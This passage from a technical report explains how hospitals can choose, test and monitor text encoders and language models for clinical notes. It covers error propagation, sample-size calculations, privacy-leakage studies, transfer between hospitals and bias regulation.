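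Harrigian and colleagues found some evidence that this is possible. A classifier could predict the patient's sex from the vectors of words about credibility in the Johns Hopkins notes with an F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.54 from the best combination of the word, its label and the medical specialty. Replacing pronouns and other gendered words with neutral ones reduced the score to 0.59. The vectors predicted race no better than those other details did. A detector normally processes notes with the pronouns left in, so it has access to the patient's sex. No published audit of stigmatising language appears to report error rates by sex and race for both a general and a clinical encoder, so an auditor cannot assume that either is more neutral.

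## Choosing, testing and monitoring an encoder in a medical pipeline

An encoder's misreading is easiest to catch when the reviewer can see the sentence that caused it. Most pipelines drop that sentence after a step or two and pass on only a label, a code or a count. A hospital choosing an encoder therefore needs to know which later steps its errors will affect, as well as how many it makes.

### How later steps hide an error

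Hartman and colleagues' de-identification network mistook "Foley", a urinary catheter, for a person. Suppose that similar software makes the same mistake in the line "Foley in since Mon, urine cloudy, cx pos", where "cx pos" means that a laboratory culture grew bacteria, and replaces "Foley" with an invented surname.

| Step | Output |
|---|---|
| De-identification | "Harris in since Mon, urine cloudy, cx pos" |
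| Extraction | Urinary infection; catheter field empty |
| Coding | Ordinary urinary tract infection |
| Search for catheter infections | Patient not in the results |
| Generated monthly summary | One catheter infection too few |

A reviewer can still find the error by comparing the first output with the original note. After extraction, the field is empty, just as it would be for a patient who never had a catheter, and after the search nobody has a reason to open the note.

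If four steps are right 98%, 95%, 95% and 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the pipeline processes about 86% of records correctly (0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97). Errors on ambiguous words are more systematic. Software that misreads "Foley" once will probably misread it in similar sentences every month, so the monthly count stays too low and the trend looks normal.

Testing only one step can make a pipeline look more reliable than it is. The generative models that Laufer and colleagues evaluated were good at naming the planned tests but often got the date wrong. A hospital that checked only the names would have missed the date errors.

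Some precautions take little effort. The pipeline can store the position of the source sentence with each extracted item, and record "no catheter" separately from "catheter not mentioned". If the notes never leave the hospital, extraction can run on the original text, so de-identification errors cannot affect it.

### A test on the hospital's own notes

Public benchmarks do not report scores by word sense, so a hospital has to measure them itself. A small team could proceed as follows.

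1. Count the abbreviations and common short words in a year of notes, and ask clinicians from several wards which ones have more than one meaning. Add devices and drugs that share a name with people.
2. Draw sentences at random for each term, taking only one per patient. Clinicians often copy text forward from earlier notes, so ten sentences from one patient may be the same sentence ten times.
3. Have two clinicians label the sense independently, with the whole note available and "unclear" as a permitted answer. If they often disagree about a term, an encoder's score on it means little.
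4. Search for extra examples of rare senses with words such as "purulent". Report these separately, because the search word makes them easier than average.
5. Compare a general and an adapted encoder of the same design and size, such as the base versions of ModernBERT and BioClinical ModernBERT. Use them as the pipeline will, frozen or fine-tuned, and repeat any fine-tuning from several random starting points. No patient should appear in both the training and the test sentences.
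6. Report recall for each sense, then for each sense within each patient group.

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for recall measured separately for each sense of a term. If 95% of uses of "discharge" mean leaving hospital, a model that always predicts that sense is 95% accurate but misses every mention of discharge from an infected wound.

The method of van Aken and colleagues adds a check across patient groups that needs no labels. They varied only the patient's age, gender or ethnicity in each note and found that BioBERT's predicted risk of death barely changed with age until the note contained MIMIC's special marker for patients over 90.

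In a sense test, the team would change "woman" to "man" and count how often the predicted sense changed. This isolates the effect of the word, but it cannot detect problems caused by clinicians writing differently about different groups. Detecting those problems requires labelled notes from real patients in each group.

#### Sample size for one term

Both encoders label the same sentences, so only the sentences on which exactly one of them is right can separate them. Let d be the share of such sentences and g the difference in accuracy. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs about

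n = [1.96 · √d + 0.84 · √(d − g²)]² / g²

sentences. Suppose that, for the wound sense of "discharge", the team expects the adapted encoder alone to be right on 10% of sentences and the general encoder alone on 3%. Then d is 0.13, g is 0.07, and

n = [1.96 × √0.13 + 0.84 × √0.1251]² / 0.0049 ≈ 206.

A term with two senses needs 412 sentences, 206 for each sense. If two clinicians each label every sentence at 30 seconds per label, they will spend about seven hours in total. If only one use in 20 has the wound sense, the team would have to sample about 4,120 sentences at random to find 206 with that sense, so it needs the keyword search.

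Comparing patient groups takes more labels, because each group has different sentences. To detect a recall of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another, the team needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.20) / 0.10² = 196

sentences per group for that one sense. For 0.90 against 0.85, the number rises to 683. Most teams will have to pool several terms to compare groups, and a small sample that shows no significant gap does not establish that the groups fare equally. With 20 separate terms, about one will show a significant difference by chance.

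### Which encoder for which use

| Use | What to try first | What should decide |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | General and adapted encoders of the same recent design | Recall by sense on local notes |
| Frozen search | A general embedding model, then the same model with medical contrastive training | Whether the right passage ranks near the top when the query contains an ambiguous word |
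| De-identification | An encoder fine-tuned on notes with diverse invented names | Missed names by patient group, and medical words wrongly removed |
| Audit instrument | Either kind of encoder, fine-tuned on labelled remarks | Sensitivity and specificity in each group |

For a classifier, a clinical encoder that is free to download needs no more compute to run than a general one of the same size, so even a small gain justifies choosing it. A general encoder is the more natural starting point for messages written by patients, or for languages that have no clinical encoder. If the hospital has thousands of labelled examples, the difference between the two may be too small to matter, and the team's time is better spent labelling examples of rare senses.

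For search, ClinicalBERT's lack of contrastive training is reason enough to start with a different encoder. For an audit, knowing the error rate for each group matters more than having the highest average score.

In de-identification, the reference labels may be wrong as well as the software. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports that a large language model with instructions written for one hospital found identifying details that other systems and the human reference labels had missed. The main test used 100 notes from a single institution. The researchers relabelled only the ten notes where the model and labels disagreed most, so the study does not measure how often reference labels are wrong in general. It does show that the labels can be incomplete, so a system with a measured recall of 0.99 may miss more than 1% of identifying details. Reviewers should read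 a sample of the passages that only one system marked.

### Using a large language model instead

A generative model can work from instructions alone, which suits a hospital with little labelled data. Spaanderman and colleagues compared openly available models on pathology and radiology reports from the Netherlands, Britain and the Czech Republic. General models with 4 to 40 billion parameters averaged 0.77 across the tasks, and those with more than 150 billion averaged 0.78. Medical models averaged 0.73, although two of the three were built on Llama 3, which was already old. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters scored 0.57.

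Breaking each task into a series of linked questions was the best way to instruct the models. It raised scores by about 13% over plain instructions, but it requires several requests per report. The researchers ran most of the models on 1 to 16 H100s, which are expensive data-centre processors. *Evaluation of Language Models in the Medical Context Under Resource-Constrained Settings* (Posada, Rueckert and colleagues, 2024) describes ordinary hospital computers as consumer-grade and unable to handle models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

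A rough estimate of running cost starts from the 2PT calculations that a model with P parameters needs to read T tokens. For a 24-billion-parameter model and the 15 billion tokens that a large hospital system writes in a year, this is

2 × 24 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10⁹ = 7.2 × 10²⁰.

A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second, a plausible rate for an H100, would take about 500 hours, or 21 days. A base-sized encoder would need 2.3 days at the speeds Sounack and colleagues measured. Renting the processor at $3 an hour would cost about $1,500 for one pass, plus the cost of generating the answers. A commercial service that charged $1 per million input tokens would cost $15,000. Both prices are illustrative, and a hospital should replace them with a current quote and multiply the result by the number of times the model has to read each note.

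On these figures, the cost of a mid-sized model is manageable for a one-off research project. An encoder has a clearer advantage when software must process every note as a clinician saves it, or when the hospital has no suitable processors.

If the model runs on the hospital's own machines, the notes stay inside the hospital. If an outside company processes identifiable notes, US privacy law generally requires a business associate agreement, a contract that binds the company to protect them. EU data protection law requires a similar contract. The hospital should also settle in writing whether the company stores the notes, where and for how long, and whether it may train models on them. A consumer chatbot account does not normally meet these conditions.

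### What adaptation costs

Clinical notes for adapting an encoder are now harder to get than computing power, since a single graphics processor can be enough. Access to MIMIC is restricted, and a hospital that uses its own notes needs permission, secure machines and staff to prepare the text.

Training on notes also creates a privacy risk, because the weights may retain patient details. Developers often publish the weights openly, even when access to the notes is restricted.

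#### Attempts to extract patient details from BERT

In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) tested this risk without endangering real patients. They filled the name placeholders in MIMIC-III with random names from US census data, trained BERT on the result, and tried to recover which conditions each of 27,906 patients had.

The simplest attack gave the model a sentence such as "Mr. John Doe is a yo patient with ___" and ranked conditions by how well they filled the gap. The table gives the AUC, the probability that a condition the patient has ranks above one the patient does not have. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

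| Method | AUC, diagnosis codes | AUC, conditions named in notes |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on the notes | 0.614 | 0.529 |
| BERT trained with the patient's name added to every sentence | 0.616 | 0.541 |
| BERT trained only on sentences that link names to conditions | 0.614 | 0.784 |
| No encoder; rank conditions by how common they are | 0.926 | 0.933 |

An attacker would have done better by guessing common conditions for every patient. Lehman and colleagues then trained a classifier on the encoder's vectors to predict diagnosis codes. It scored 0.917 with the patient's name in the sentence and 0.932 without it, so including the name did not help. Attempts to tell whether a name had appeared in the training notes scored 0.508.

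The encoder could retain names when the training text repeated them enough. After training only on sentences that linked names to conditions, it was given patients' first names and distinguished the surnames of patients in that text from those of other patients with an AUC of 0.733. Only 0.3% of sentences in real MIMIC notes mention the patient's surname, which makes names unusually hard to recover from a model trained on them.

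A more advanced attack, which generated text from the encoder, was inconclusive. Among generated sentences that contained a patient's name, 23.5% also contained one of that patient's conditions, compared with 12.2% for ordinary BERT, which was never trained on the notes. But many of the "names" were words such as "young" and "date", so the ambiguity that makes de-identification difficult also makes leaks hard to measure. Lehman and colleagues advise releasing only models trained on fully de-identified notes.

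#### Newer results from generative models

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found much more serious leakage in a generative model. They trained a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5 for three passes over 378,035 identifiable notes from family practices, then prompted it with different amounts of information about a patient.

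When the model was given only public facts such as age, occupation and marital status, about 5% of the text it generated matched the patient's notes, and attempts to recover sensitive diagnoses did no better than chance. When it was given the patient's name and date of birth, the visit date, the provider and the practice, 95.9% of its outputs contained at least one copied passage of 30 tokens or more. The AUC was 0.91 for inferring that a patient had had an abortion and 0.82 for HIV. These figures were lower by 0.29 and 0.32 for similar patients whose notes were not in the training data, so the model had learned facts about individuals.

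Billing staff, relatives or anyone who sees an appointment reminder could have such details. Some of the copying was harmless, since 36% of the copied tokens came from templates. The study also deliberately tested a bad case, in which the notes kept their identifiers and every patient in the training data had at least one sensitive diagnosis.

Other recent tests found less leakage. Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tried to tell whether a given record had been in a model's training data and found "limited but measurable" leakage. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) found no reliable reconstruction of individual patients from a generative model of health records, though the model weakly retained labels the researchers had planted at random.

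Encoders are probably safer than generative models, because they do not readily write text. But the 2021 and 2026 studies also used different notes. MIMIC seldom mentions names, whereas the family-practice notes apparently open with the visit details that the attack used. Nobody appears to have tried the appointment-detail attack on an encoder trained on identifiable notes, so a hospital should protect the weights of such a model as carefully as the notes.

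De-identifying the notes and removing duplicate passages before training should reduce the risk. Ronaghi and colleagues found that 37.5% of the copied passages that were revealing and unique to one patient appeared in several of that patient's notes. Patients whose names the de-identification software tends to miss remain at greater risk. A hospital can avoid training on notes by adapting an encoder on published clinical text, which gave most of the benefit on at least one hospital task.

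### Moving to another hospital

An encoder that passes its test at one hospital may fail at another because the abbreviations, templates and patients' diseases are different. A model adapted on intensive-care notes has had little training on psychiatric or dental text, and one adapted in English may split ordinary words of another language into fragments. The fine-tuned output layer also reflects how often each sense of a term occurred at the first hospital, which explains how a model that did well in Minnesota could misread every "PA" in Taiwan.

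Recent results for classifiers moved to a new hospital range from almost no loss of performance to a serious one. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) trained a classifier at one hospital and used it unchanged at two others. The area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.887 at the home hospital, 0.884 at the second and 0.816 at the third. On later notes, from 2018 to 2022, the score fell by less than 0.01 at both hospitals where this was tested, so the change of hospital mattered more than the passage of time.

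*GS-BrainText* (2026) tested EdIE-R, a system of hand-written rules, on brain-scan reports from several Scottish health boards. Its F1 ranged from 86.1 to 98.1 across boards and from 77.6 to 91.7 across age groups. EdIE-R uses no pretrained encoder, so these gaps come from differences in the reports and in the conditions they describe. Switching encoders would not necessarily remove such gaps.

A mismatch between training data and new data is easier to notice with coded records than with text. In *Tokenization Tradeoffs in Structured EHR Foundation Models* (2026), researchers moved a model of coded records from the SickKids children's hospital to MIMIC, and 69.8% of the new data fell outside its vocabulary. Its average AUC was 0.815, compared with 0.842 for a model trained on MIMIC. A text encoder would not show a mismatch this way, because it splits any unfamiliar word into pieces that are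 in its vocabulary and still returns a vector.

A lower score in another language can also reflect a harder task. On soft-tissue tumours, the best generative models that Spaanderman and colleagues tested scored 0.76 on English reports and 0.70 on Dutch ones. Human annotators also agreed less on the Dutch reports (0.68, compared with 0.73 on the English ones). A hospital should therefore measure agreement between its own clinicians before attributing a lower score to the model.

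### What to monitor after launch

The team can track some warning signs without labeled data, including how many pieces the tokenizer makes per word, how often new abbreviations appear, and what share of notes from each ward produces an empty field. A jump in any of these may follow a new template, a new drug or the opening of a clinic. The team should also record every software change, since an update to the tokenizer or the de-identification step can alter the encoder's input even if the encoder stays the same.

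These signals cannot show whether the model still interprets a word correctly. If flagged wound infections fall by a third, the wards may have had fewer infections, or the model may have started missing them. To find out which, someone has to label a fresh random sample of notes, including notes in which the model found nothing.

With 100 labelled sentences a month and a true accuracy of 0.90, the standard error is 3 percentage points, so the team can reliably detect only a large fall in accuracy from one month's sample. Pooling three months reduces the standard error to 1.7 points. The team should also keep a fixed set of difficult sentences and rerun it after every update. Measuring results by age, sex, ethnicity and language takes longer, but is still worthwhile because an average can hide a gap as wide as the one between age groups in Scotland.

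The hospital should decide before launch what score will make it stop using the model, and who has the authority to stop it. Clinicians' corrections are also useful if the software links each one to the original sentence, but they are a biased sample because clinicians correct only the errors they notice.

### Legal duties to test for bias

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to look for harmful bias in their data and correct it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems was ready by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month. Many text tools, such as a search engine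 for research notes, may never count as high-risk.

The same regulation already makes testing by patient group easier. Its Article 4a lets hospitals and developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must restrict access, keep the data from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require hospitals that only use a system to test it.

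In the United States, the most relevant federal rule is a 2024 regulation implementing Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in federally funded health care. From May 2025, it required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, sex, age or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. The 2024 text does not require a particular test. Because it covers tools that support decisions about care, it may not apply to a de-identification step or a research search engine. The rule may have been amended since, so hospitals would need to check the current version.
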